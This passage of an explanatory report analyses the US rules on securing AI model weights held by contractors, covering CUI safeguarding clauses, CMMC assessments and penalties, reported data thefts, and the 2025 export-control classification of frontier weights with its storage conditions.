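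Confidential computing narrows the gap by using features of the chip to shield a running program and its data from the machine's own administrators. SP 800-171 does not require it, but the defence clause might. The clause requires contractors to go beyond the NIST list when they reasonably determine that their circumstances call for it. It also defines "adequate security" as protection in proportion to the consequences and probability of loss. Because stolen weights cannot be recovered, the clause could justify measures well beyond the 110 NIST requirements. But the contractor first decides whether extra measures are needed, and it would have to pay for them.

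The clause also lets a contractor ask the department's chief information officer to rule that a requirement that makes no sense for a cluster does not apply, or to accept an equally effective alternative. A contractor that leaves the links between its accelerators unencrypted would be wise to get such a ruling in writing before an assessor asks about them.

### Logs, hardware and the building

The contractor must log enough activity to investigate misuse and trace each action to a person. A log of who opened which file is less useful on a cluster than on a file server, because legitimate jobs read the weights all day and a theft may look like another read. The contractor learns more from rarer events, such as a new account gaining access to the checkpoint directory, a backup going to an unfamiliar destination, or an unusual volume of outgoing data. Revision 2 requires contractors to review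 and correlate their logs but leaves them to decide what counts as suspicious.

When a program crashes, some systems automatically save the contents of its memory in a file so engineers can find the fault. If the program was serving weights B, that file may contain pieces of the model, so the contractor should either turn the feature off or send the files to storage inside the boundary.

Media rules require the contractor to erase or destroy equipment that contains CUI before discarding or reusing it. Ordinary accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but many servers also keep copies of the weights on local drives so that the model loads faster. Hardware fails often in large clusters, and the contractor may be used to returning broken drives to the manufacturer for a refund. It must now erase them first, which may be impossible if the drive no longer works.

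Physical protection means locking rooms, escorting visitors and recording who enters. A company that rents space in a shared data centre could put its servers in a locked cage. It must also supervise repair technicians who lack authorisation, including the landlord's staff who replace failed parts at night. Only two of the 110 requirements cover personnel security. The company must screen people before giving them access and protect the system when they leave or change jobs.

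### Renting the cluster from a cloud company

Many contractors rent GPUs instead of buying them. If an outside cloud provider will store, process or transmit the CUI, the clause requires the contractor to make sure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services. The provider must also comply with the clause's terms on incident reporting, malicious software, preservation of evidence and forensic access.

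The FedRAMP requirement limits the choice of supplier. A specialist GPU company may offer the newest chips at the best price, but weights B cannot go there unless the company can show FedRAMP equivalence. The requirement also covers brief use, so an engineer may not rent a few extra servers from such a supplier for a weekend experiment, even if the files are deleted on Monday.

A contractor remains responsible for some of the safeguards even when it uses a suitable provider. The provider may manage the building, the hardware and the software that separates its customers, but the contractor decides which of its staff can read the checkpoint directory. The contractor is also responsible if it leaves a storage folder open to the internet, even on a compliant cloud.

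The clause also applies to subcontractors whose work involves covered defense information. A firm that tests the model by querying it through a controlled interface may need fewer safeguards than one that receives the weights, but the contractor must decide whether the firm's work involves such information, consulting the contracting officer if necessary.

### The first 72 hours

A contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The safeguarding clause counts copying information to unauthorised media as a compromise, so the contractor must report even without proof that the weights left the building. It must also check for further damage, including on other parts of its network the intruder may have reached. Reports go through a Pentagon website that requires a special digital certificate, which the contractor should obtain well before any incident.

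The reporting period begins when a theft is discovered, so a theft that nobody notices never triggers a report. This may be tolerable for a leaked document, since its contents sometimes surface in public, but a state that steals weights can run the model in private for years.

After an incident, the contractor must preserve images (complete copies of stored data) of all systems it knows were affected, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after reporting. Imaging an office laptop is routine, but imaging hundreds of servers and their shared storage could take petabytes of spare capacity. An operator's first instinct is to cut the power, which may stop a theft in progress but erases any evidence in memory. The contractor needs to decide in advance when to disconnect a server from the network and leave it running instead.

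The Pentagon may then ask for the preserved media, which could include the contractor's original commercial weights as well as the CUI version. The clause requires the government to protect proprietary information it obtains this way, and asks the contractor to mark that information where practicable. It also allows the government to share some information outside the department for purposes such as law enforcement and national security. A company whose main asset is its weights will want to settle how that material would be handled before an incident occurs.

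Contracting officers may not treat a reported incident on its own as evidence of inadequate security, and must weigh it against the contractor's overall compliance. This protection is sensible because a company that expected punishment for every report might look less carefully for intruders.

### The proposed government-wide contract rule

If weights B had come from a civilian agency, the contractor's duties would depend more on the individual contract. Civilian agencies have no common equivalent of the defence clause, although some have their own requirements. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes the requirements of the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.

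A common rule has been in preparation for years. The Federal Register (2025) published a proposal in January 2025, more than eight years after the National Archives issued the CUI regulation that it would carry into contracts. The council that writes federal procurement rules then published a revised version on 23 June 2026, with comments due a month later. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) compares the versions. The main terms are these:

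| Subject | Revised proposal of June 2026 | Defence clause |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | SP 800-171 Revision 3 | SP 800-171 Revision 2 |
| Enhanced requirements | Agency may add selected SP 800-172 controls for critical programs or high value assets | None in the clause itself |
| Cloud hosting | Equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate | Equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of discovery | Within 72 hours of discovery |
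| Preserving system images | At least 90 days | At least 90 days |

The January 2025 version gave contractors only eight hours to report incidents, including suspected ones. The revision no longer covers suspected incidents and removes language about contractors' liability.

The most useful change for AI developers may be a standard form that the agency would have to complete for each contract, identifying the CUI involved and stating whether enhanced requirements apply. A contractor about to fine-tune a model could ask the agency to list the resulting weights on the form or confirm that they are not CUI. But an official who is thinking of the training documents could easily leave out the model.

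The proposal had no timetable for taking effect, and it does not bind a contractor until a final rule puts the clause into that contractor's contract. If the council adopts this version while the Pentagon keeps Revision 2, a company with both civilian and defence customers could have to meet different editions of the same standard on one cluster.

### The AI security framework in the 2026 defence act

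Congress has also told the Pentagon to write security rules specifically for AI, in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (AGORA database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The act became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 deals with procurement, while section 1512 concerns AI systems used within the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

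Section 1513 calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI and machine-learning technology that the Pentagon acquires. The Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements. The framework will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such technology for the Pentagon, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

Weights B should fall within that scope, since storing and hosting a model means storing and hosting its weights. The framework would also be more useful than SP 800-171 if it dealt with weights in memory, automated access and tampering, which the older standard covers poorly. Weights C, the weights of the frontier model that its owner developed without a government contract, would remain outside the scope unless the Pentagon acquired the model. Even then, the department might buy only access, and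 the framework would have to specify whether the company's own copy was covered.

The framework is meant to build on CMMC, and Congress directed the department to write it into both that scheme and the defence procurement rules. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase and began a review, and by September its chief information officer was calling for a more dynamic program, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The act's AI requirements therefore depend on a scheme whose final form is uncertain. In the meantime, the contractor with weights B has to meet Revision 2 and decide for itself, under the clause's general duty of adequate security, how to protect the copies in its servers' memory.

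## Checking compliance: audits, penalties and known thefts

The Pentagon has written the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 into contracts involving CUI since 2016, but for years it had no regular way to check whether contractors met them. The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors met them inconsistently, and in 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response. This history comes from *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. CMMC adds few security requirements, and its main purpose is to make contractors prove that they meet the existing ones.

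### Who does the checking

CMMC has three levels, and the second has two versions.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information that is not CUI | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive CUI | 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years |
| 2, certified | Defence-related CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
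| 3 | CUI in critical programs | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The Pentagon office that needs the work chooses the CMMC level, so the protection of weights B depends partly on whether an official recognises what a fine-tuned model is worth. If the weights are controlled technical information, Level 2 certification would be a natural fit. Level 3 would suit a model that a foreign state is likely to want. But few of the officials involved have had any training in CMMC. The program's managers wanted about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the relevant staff, to take an introductory course within a year. GAO found that 267 had finished it by September 2025.

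CMMC applies only to contractors' own systems under Pentagon contracts, so it doesn't cover weights C and would not normally cover weights A.

For a certified assessment, the contractor hires a private firm known as a C3PAO. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises these firms under a contract with the Pentagon. The assessors ask for evidence on each of the 320 objectives that make up the 110 requirements. They accept only final documents, so a draft access policy for the checkpoint directory does not count as evidence.

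### The suspension of third-party assessment

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and added self-assessment requirements to new contracts. Phase II would have required certification by an outside firm for many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Reassessing CMMC* (2026) quotes the department's reasons, which included "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors. Under a companion memo, contracting officers were to remove the third-party and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

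A task force then began a 60-day review and asked contractors for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, SC Media reported in September. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Meanwhile, the contractor with weights B assesses itself. It must still post its score in a Pentagon database and affirm its compliance every year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). The government can still send its own assessors, but it has too few to visit most contractors.

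There were too few private assessors to meet the expected demand. The Pentagon expected about 76,000 businesses to need certification, at an estimated $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. With one assessment every three years, that comes to roughly 25,000 assessments a year. By August 2026 there were just over 110 authorised firms, so each would have needed to complete about 230 a year. Contractors had obtained only about 2,000 certifications since early 2025, according to The Cyber AB (2026).

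Supporters of outside assessment think the Pentagon should fix these problems without giving up verification. Katie Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* against loosening the standard. The research organisation MITRE (2024) called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" and pointed to the intrusions since 2017. The Cyber AB, whose existence depends on the program, agrees but concedes that much of the paperwork does little for security.

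Cost is a serious objection for a machine shop with twenty employees, but much less so for a company that trains AI models. At the estimated price, an assessment would probably cost less than one of the several hundred GPU servers in the cluster. Yet the suspension excuses both companies from the assessment.

### Working out a score

Contractors and outside assessors use the same scoring method, which appears in federal regulations as eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it does not meet:

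- five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI
- three points if the effect on security is specific and confined
- one point if the effect is limited or indirect

Two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses five points if nobody uses multifactor login, but three if only remote users and administrators do. It loses five points if it has no encryption, but three if it encrypts the data with a module that lacks government validation. A contractor that met none of the requirements would score −203.

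Suppose the company with weights B assesses its cluster and finds six problems.

| Finding | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users log in with only a password, though administrators and remote users need a second factor | 3 |
| The encryption module has no government validation | 3 |
| The whole research team can download checkpoints, whether or not their work requires it | 3 |
| The network allows all traffic that no rule forbids | 5 |
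| Staff review logs separately for each system and never correlate them | 5 |
| Nothing limits failed login attempts | 1 |

The deductions total 20, so the company scores 90. Under the full CMMC rule, also in the eCFR, a contractor that scores at least 88 can pass conditionally and then has 180 days to fix what remains. However, it can generally postpone only one-point items, with an exception for unvalidated encryption, so this company would have to fix the other four problems before it could pass even conditionally.

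The point values in the scoring system reflect the risk to an ordinary office network. If the company fixed its network rules and log reviews, its score would rise to 100, yet everyone on the research team could still copy the model. An assessor would deduct points for the readable copy of the model weights in each server's memory only after deciding that a requirement covers it.

Documentation can also change the result of an assessment. An assessor cannot complete the assessment or give a score without an up-to-date system security plan, which describes the systems in scope. If the contractor uses the plan to document a lasting exception for equipment that cannot comply, the assessor will treat the requirement as met. The assessor will do the same if the Pentagon's chief information officer has accepted an alternative safeguard, provided that the plan includes the ruling and the system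 has not changed. A contractor that gets such a ruling on the unencrypted links between its accelerators would therefore need to include it in the plan.

Each of the 24 additional requirements at Level 3 is worth one point. A contractor must have a perfect Level 2 score before the government will begin a Level 3 assessment.

### What audits and assessments have found

There is little evidence on how many contractors comply. The inspector general's 2019 audit examined systems at nine contractors. Some had not scanned their networks for vulnerabilities, and some had left vulnerabilities unfixed, according to the summary in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. These are basic failures, but nine companies are too few to estimate the compliance rate among the roughly 200,000 that supply the Pentagon.

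Later audits have mostly examined the system for checking compliance. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 of the private assessment firms and found that officials had enforced ten of the 12 conditions a firm had to meet before it could assess anyone. The Cyber AB had authorised all 11 firms without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. In four cases it had not checked that the quality control lead was certified, and in two it had not kept a signed agreement and code of conduct.

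The audit showed that the Pentagon could not be sure these firms were qualified, though it did not show that they had assessed any contractor badly. The inspector general attributed this uncertainty to the lack of a quality assurance process in the chief information officer's office. Five of the report's ten recommendations were unresolved when it came out. The auditors did find that government assessors had generally made sure the firms' own computers met SP 800-171.

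In its 2026 review, GAO also judged that the Pentagon's plans for managing the program covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy. They only partly covered the seventh, which concerns outside factors such as the supply of assessors. Officials had planned to waive assessments if assessors were in short supply, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. Four months later, the Pentagon suspended the requirement altogether.

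The 2,000 or so certifications are the largest set of independently checked results, but they do not give a compliance rate either. The companies that sought certification before it became compulsory were probably among the best prepared, and the total excludes those that tried and failed. It is less than 3 percent of the businesses the Pentagon expected to certify.

The Cyber AB's experience gives better reason to doubt self-assessment. It had to meet SP 800-171 itself, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest found in most companies, where the technical staff who report a gap may be reporting their own failure to their managers. The Cyber AB promotes outside assessment, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the admission is also against its interest because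 it oversees the standard.

Two vendor surveys from August 2026 reached similar conclusions. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covered surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell products or services to contractors that need to comply, so their findings are weak evidence.

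### Penalties for false claims

A contractor that exaggerates its score risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. An insider can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* emphasises that this risk remains despite the suspension of CMMC's second phase.

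MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, had the widest documented gap between a reported score and a checked one. It gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142, 246 points lower. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the federal cloud standard, and for three years it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company had acknowledged these facts and would pay $4.6 million.

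The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020 for a "fictitious" environment rather than any real system that held defence information. It also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. In September 2025 the university's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000, without admitting liability. For an AI developer, a good score for the corporate network is irrelevant if the weights are on a research cluster that nobody assessed.

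Raytheon, a large contractor with ample resources, used an internal development system for unclassified work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021, according to the Justice Department's May 2025 announcement. The government alleged that the system had no security plan and lacked other required controls. Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing, which had since acquired the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million without admitting liability.

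All three cases began with lawsuits by insiders, and the government did not have to prove that anyone had stolen data, so the law is useful even against thefts that nobody notices. But it punishes false statements, so a contractor that honestly reports a low score does not violate it merely by having weak security. The damages also depend on what the government paid, not on the value of what the contractor left exposed, so a company with a small contract and a very valuable model might face a modest penalty.

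The Cyber AB argues that the threat of these lawsuits has not made self-assessment reliable. The settlements cannot show whether this is true, because they include only companies that someone reported and leave out those that the law deterred.

### Thefts of unclassified defence data

Public evidence covers only thefts that someone detected and disclosed, so it probably overrepresents careless attackers. The best-documented cases date from before CMMC assessments became compulsory, and none involves model weights. They are still the closest available record of what happens when a capable attacker targets sensitive files on a contractor's ordinary network.

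Export controls restrict who may lawfully receive data, but they don't by themselves secure the systems that hold it. In a 2016 case, Australian officials said an intruder spent months inside an aerospace subcontractor's network and took some 30 gigabytes of data, including US export-controlled data on the F-35 fighter. The company had about 50 employees, one of whom ran all of its IT, and it lacked basic security controls. The intruder got in through a flaw in a helpdesk program that the company had left unpatched for a year. Its internet-facing services also still accepted default passwords, such as "guest" for the guest account.

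A joint advisory from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the National Security Agency in October 2022 described a more determined attack on an unnamed American defence company. Several groups had probably broken in, and some had access to the company's email server as early as January 2021. Government responders did not arrive until November 2021, and intruders remained active until January 2022. The intruders used a stolen administrator account, exploited flaws in the email server in early March 2021, moved between machines with a widely available programming toolkit, and collected sensitive files with a custom program.

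The company in this case had some controls, including accounts, passwords and an administrator role, but the attackers defeated them with valid credentials. The company did not notice for months, which suggests that monitoring was either missing or badly run. The agencies did not publish an assessment of the company against SP 800-171, and they could not establish how the attackers first got in. Their advice included multifactor login, network segmentation and closer monitoring of administrator accounts, most of which the standard already required in some form.

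The theft most relevant to weights happened in January and February 2018, just after the Pentagon's end-of-2017 deadline for contractors to implement SP 800-171. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had broken into a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. They took 614 gigabytes of material, including signals and sensor data, information on submarine cryptographic systems and details of a secret project called Sea Dragon. The files were on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials said the material could be considered classified when combined. The public account does not establish which controls the contractor had in place, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it had complied with the rules.

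The amount is about three-quarters of what a thief would have to copy to steal an 800-gigabyte model. The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal only if the contractor limits outgoing traffic or has someone watching it.

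## Classifying weights under the January 2025 export rule

CUI rules do not cover weights C, the weights of the frontier model that a company trained with its own money for its own business. BIS tried to bring such weights under export control with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. The rule created the classification ECCN 4E091 for them. Most of the rule dealt with AI chips, including national quotas, but its provisions on weights can be read separately.

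Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The classification was therefore never tested in practice. It is still useful to anyone who holds weights, because it shows which weights BIS thought were worth controlling and how securely it thought companies should store them abroad.

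### Why BIS controlled weights as well as chips

BIS had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 to stop certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI themselves. Those controls do little to stop them from using a model that someone else has already trained. BIS argued that a hostile state might obtain or reverse-engineer a model's architecture and code, but could not use them without the weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. Controlling both chips and weights would therefore keep it from either acquiring a trained model or training one.

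Someone who has the weights can also change the model, which makes it easier to remove the safeguards developers add, such as those meant to stop a chatbot from helping users build a biological weapon. BIS mainly feared military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

The last reason was that a leak is permanent. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, according to public reporting that BIS considered credible. Unlike a smuggled chip, stolen weights can be copied and spread anywhere at once. BIS warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could have permanent access to everything the model can do. It saw some risk even in sending weights to a vetted company in an allied country, and it wanted to examine exports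 to allies as well as to rivals.

### The threshold

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights, or "parameters", of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition.

BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of capability, relying on research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. The measure is also practical, because developers budget operations before training and can predict whether the finished weights will need a licence.

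The law firm Perkins Coie estimated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that the threshold was about double the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time. On that estimate, the control applied to no existing model. BIS chose the figure because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered models of similar size. BIS also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

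### Counting the operations

The entry in the control list explains how to count training operations. In one layer of a neural network with N weights, calculating an output for each item of training data takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how to adjust each weight takes another 4N. The total is 6N operations per item, or 6ND for a dataset of D items. In a language model, the items are tokens.

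Suppose that weights C have 400 billion parameters and that the company trained them on 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³) = 1.008 × 10²⁶

This is just over the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion training tokens, so the company could have avoided the control by leaving out less than 1 percent of its training data.

| Version of the model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over the line? |
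|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.008 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Slightly less data | 400 billion | 41 trillion | 0.984 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Slightly smaller model | 390 billion | 42 trillion | 0.983 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Less data, then fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 400 billion | 41.7 trillion | 1.001 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Users would probably not notice the difference between the first three. The same problem arises within a single training run, because a checkpoint saved shortly before the run reached 10²⁶ operations would not be controlled, but one saved the next day might be.

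The formula is only an estimate. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number used per token, because the entry's threshold is based on the operations that training requires. A company close to the threshold would have to calculate from the details of its model's design instead of the parameter count it advertises.

### Training after pre-training

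Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, to follow instructions or do particular kinds of work. The count included this later training, so the model in the last row of the table came under the control only when the company fine-tuned it. If different teams handled the two stages, someone would have to keep a running total for each model and tell the export lawyers when the total came close to the limit.

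Reinforcement learning makes the count harder. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Suppose the 41-trillion-token version generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on 300 billion of them. The training adds 0.007 × 10²⁶ operations, for a total of 0.991 × 10²⁶. Generating the attempts takes only the forward calculation, at 2N operations per token, but the number of tokens is large enough to add another 0.012 × 10²⁶. If those operations count, the total is 1.003 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶.

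The entry does not mention reinforcement learning, and its notes leave unclear whether the operations used to generate a model's attempts count. One note counts the operations needed for "all steps" of pre-training and later training, which suggests that they do. But the same note excludes the collection and curation of training data, and a separate note counts the work of generating data with other models only in some cases. A company in this position would have been wise to ask BIS.

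That separate note, the most far-reaching part of the count, applied when more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate the data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train that model.

Suppose the company uses weights C to write most of the training text for a small model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training the small model takes only 0.012 × 10²⁶ operations, but the total must include the 1.008 × 10²⁶ for weights C, so the small model is controlled. This makes some sense, since developers use this method to pass on a large model's abilities with little computation. Otherwise, a company could have exported a small imitation of a model whose own weights needed a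 licence. But the note could also control a small model that learned only a harmless task, such as summarising emails.

When several unpublished models supplied the data, the developer added only the training operations of the model that had used the most, and counted no operation twice.

### Published weights and weaker models

The entry did not control published weights, in line with BIS's general practice for published technology. It also excluded models that a developer built from published weights using additional training of up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry's figure is binding because the preamble is not part of the regulation.

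For example, a developer might take an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and add 2.2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, but the new weights are not controlled because the addition is within the limit. Adding 3 × 10²⁵ instead would exceed the limit, so the new weights would be controlled. For larger open-weight models, whether the new weights are controlled could depend on whether the 25 percent refers to the original training or to the total. The entry is unclear on this, and Perkins Coie read it as the total.

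Another exclusion covered closed-weight models that had fallen behind the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. The preamble describes this as an exclusion for less powerful models, but the test in the entry was based on training operations rather than performance. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was judged by a range of widely used benchmarks. Any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations than the threshold was excluded.

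If the answer were 3 × 10²⁶, weights C would no longer need a licence, even if good engineering had made them better than the published model. A badly trained closed-weight model that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations would still need one, even if it performed worse than the published model. To give companies some certainty, BIS specified that the number should not fall when training methods improved.

A company could apply this exclusion itself by relying on published guidance from BIS or a published technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

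### The licence requirement and its one exception

The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, to send them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. BIS exempted most foreign staff of US companies and of companies from favoured destinations.

Of the 18 favoured destinations besides the United States, 12 were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Poland and Portugal were not on the list, although both are members of NATO and the European Union.

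The only licence exception for controlled weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), allowed a company to send weights abroad without applying for a licence if three conditions held. The recipient or its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 destinations. The recipient also had to be located outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. Finally, the facility storing the weights had to meet the security conditions described below.

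The owner of weights C could therefore copy them to its own data centre in Ireland, or even in Brazil, without a licence. BIS wanted to allow this because American developers may need to keep models near their foreign customers to serve them well.

### How BIS would have treated allies

The rule contains three different answers to how BIS would decide a licence application for an ally. One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to "every" application involving controlled weights. The next page limits this presumption to destinations off the list and applies a presumption of approval to those on it. The law firm Wiley reported the second version in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* (2025).

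Section 742.6(b)(14) sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed destinations. Perkins Coie described the policy in the same way. A German company with a German parent therefore did not face a presumption of denial. However, the presumption of approval for such a company appears only in the preamble, not in the regulation.

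The regulation also refers to where the recipient is headquartered, while the preamble refers to where the weights are going, and this difference produces some odd results.

| Where the weights go | Result under the regulation |
|---|---|
| A US company's own data centre in Ireland | No licence needed, if the storage conditions are met |
| A German company's data centre in Brazil | No licence needed, if the storage conditions are met |
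| A Brazilian company's data centre in Germany | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A US company's own data centre in China | Licence needed, no presumption stated |

The last result is probably a drafting error, since the preamble would apply a presumption of denial. BIS could still have refused the licence, and other parts of the export regulations might have blocked the transfer.

### Models trained abroad and foreign customers of US clouds

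Companies could easily avoid a control on exports from the United States if they could train their models elsewhere, so the rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to US export regulations. BIS believed that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

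Suppose a French company trains a model in Lyon with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips. The weights are subject to US rules even if no American worked on them and they never entered the United States. The company could send them to its own data centre in Brazil under the licence exception, but it would need a licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would presume against granting it. The weights would stay controlled even if the company later fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled hardware or quantized it, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely.

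The rule also dealt with foreign-owned companies that rent computing power in the United States. If an American cloud provider trains a model for the US subsidiary of a Singaporean company and hands over the weights in Virginia, the weights have not left the country, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent within minutes.

BIS responded with a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that an exporter should look into before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped train a controlled model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation if the customer later exported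 the weights without a licence.

This did not prohibit the training or require a licence for handing over the weights within the United States. It would have worked largely only if customers answered honestly, though asking the question at least put the provider on notice.

### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

The security conditions came from supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. The supplement was written for data centres that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of AI chips. BIS applied three of its paragraphs to any facility that stored controlled weights under the licence exception, including facilities in allied countries.

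**Paragraph 14** set the general level of security. The facility had to follow SP 800-53, the federal government's catalogue of security controls, at the level that FedRAMP requires for its most sensitive cloud services. It also had to adopt nine specific controls from the catalogue, including continuous guards and a security operations centre. The facility had to treat the weights, and any proprietary techniques for training advanced AI, as highly sensitive for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The areas that held the servers could not have windows. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year.

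Paragraph 15 covered threats specific to AI. The operator had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, keep logs of use, and store the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit the rate at which each could send out data to what its legitimate purpose required.

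If the capped rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API that accepts only certain kinds of request. For the example's 800-gigabyte model, the six-month limit is about 51 kilobytes per second. A person chatting with a model receives perhaps a few hundred bytes of text per second, so a service with a couple of hundred people online would exceed the limit, but a chat service normally runs through a narrow API anyway.

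The condition would have been much harder to meet for the connections that staff use. An engineer's ordinary file-sharing link to the checkpoint directory would have complied only if it was too slow to be useful. Read literally, the paragraph might also have covered the link that loads the weights from storage into the GPUs, which has to move all 800 gigabytes in a reasonable time. BIS would probably have had to clarify this.

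**Paragraph 18** required the operator to have a vetting plan for everyone with access to the facility or its systems, and a program to detect insider threats. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone on a US sanctions list, or to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies from those places could qualify after extra vetting. The operator did the vetting itself, so it did not amount to a clearance.

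These conditions were considerably stricter than the ones that the contractor with weights B has to meet for CUI.

| | Controlled weights abroad | CUI on a contractor's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SP 800-53 at FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls | SP 800-171, based on controls for moderate sensitivity |
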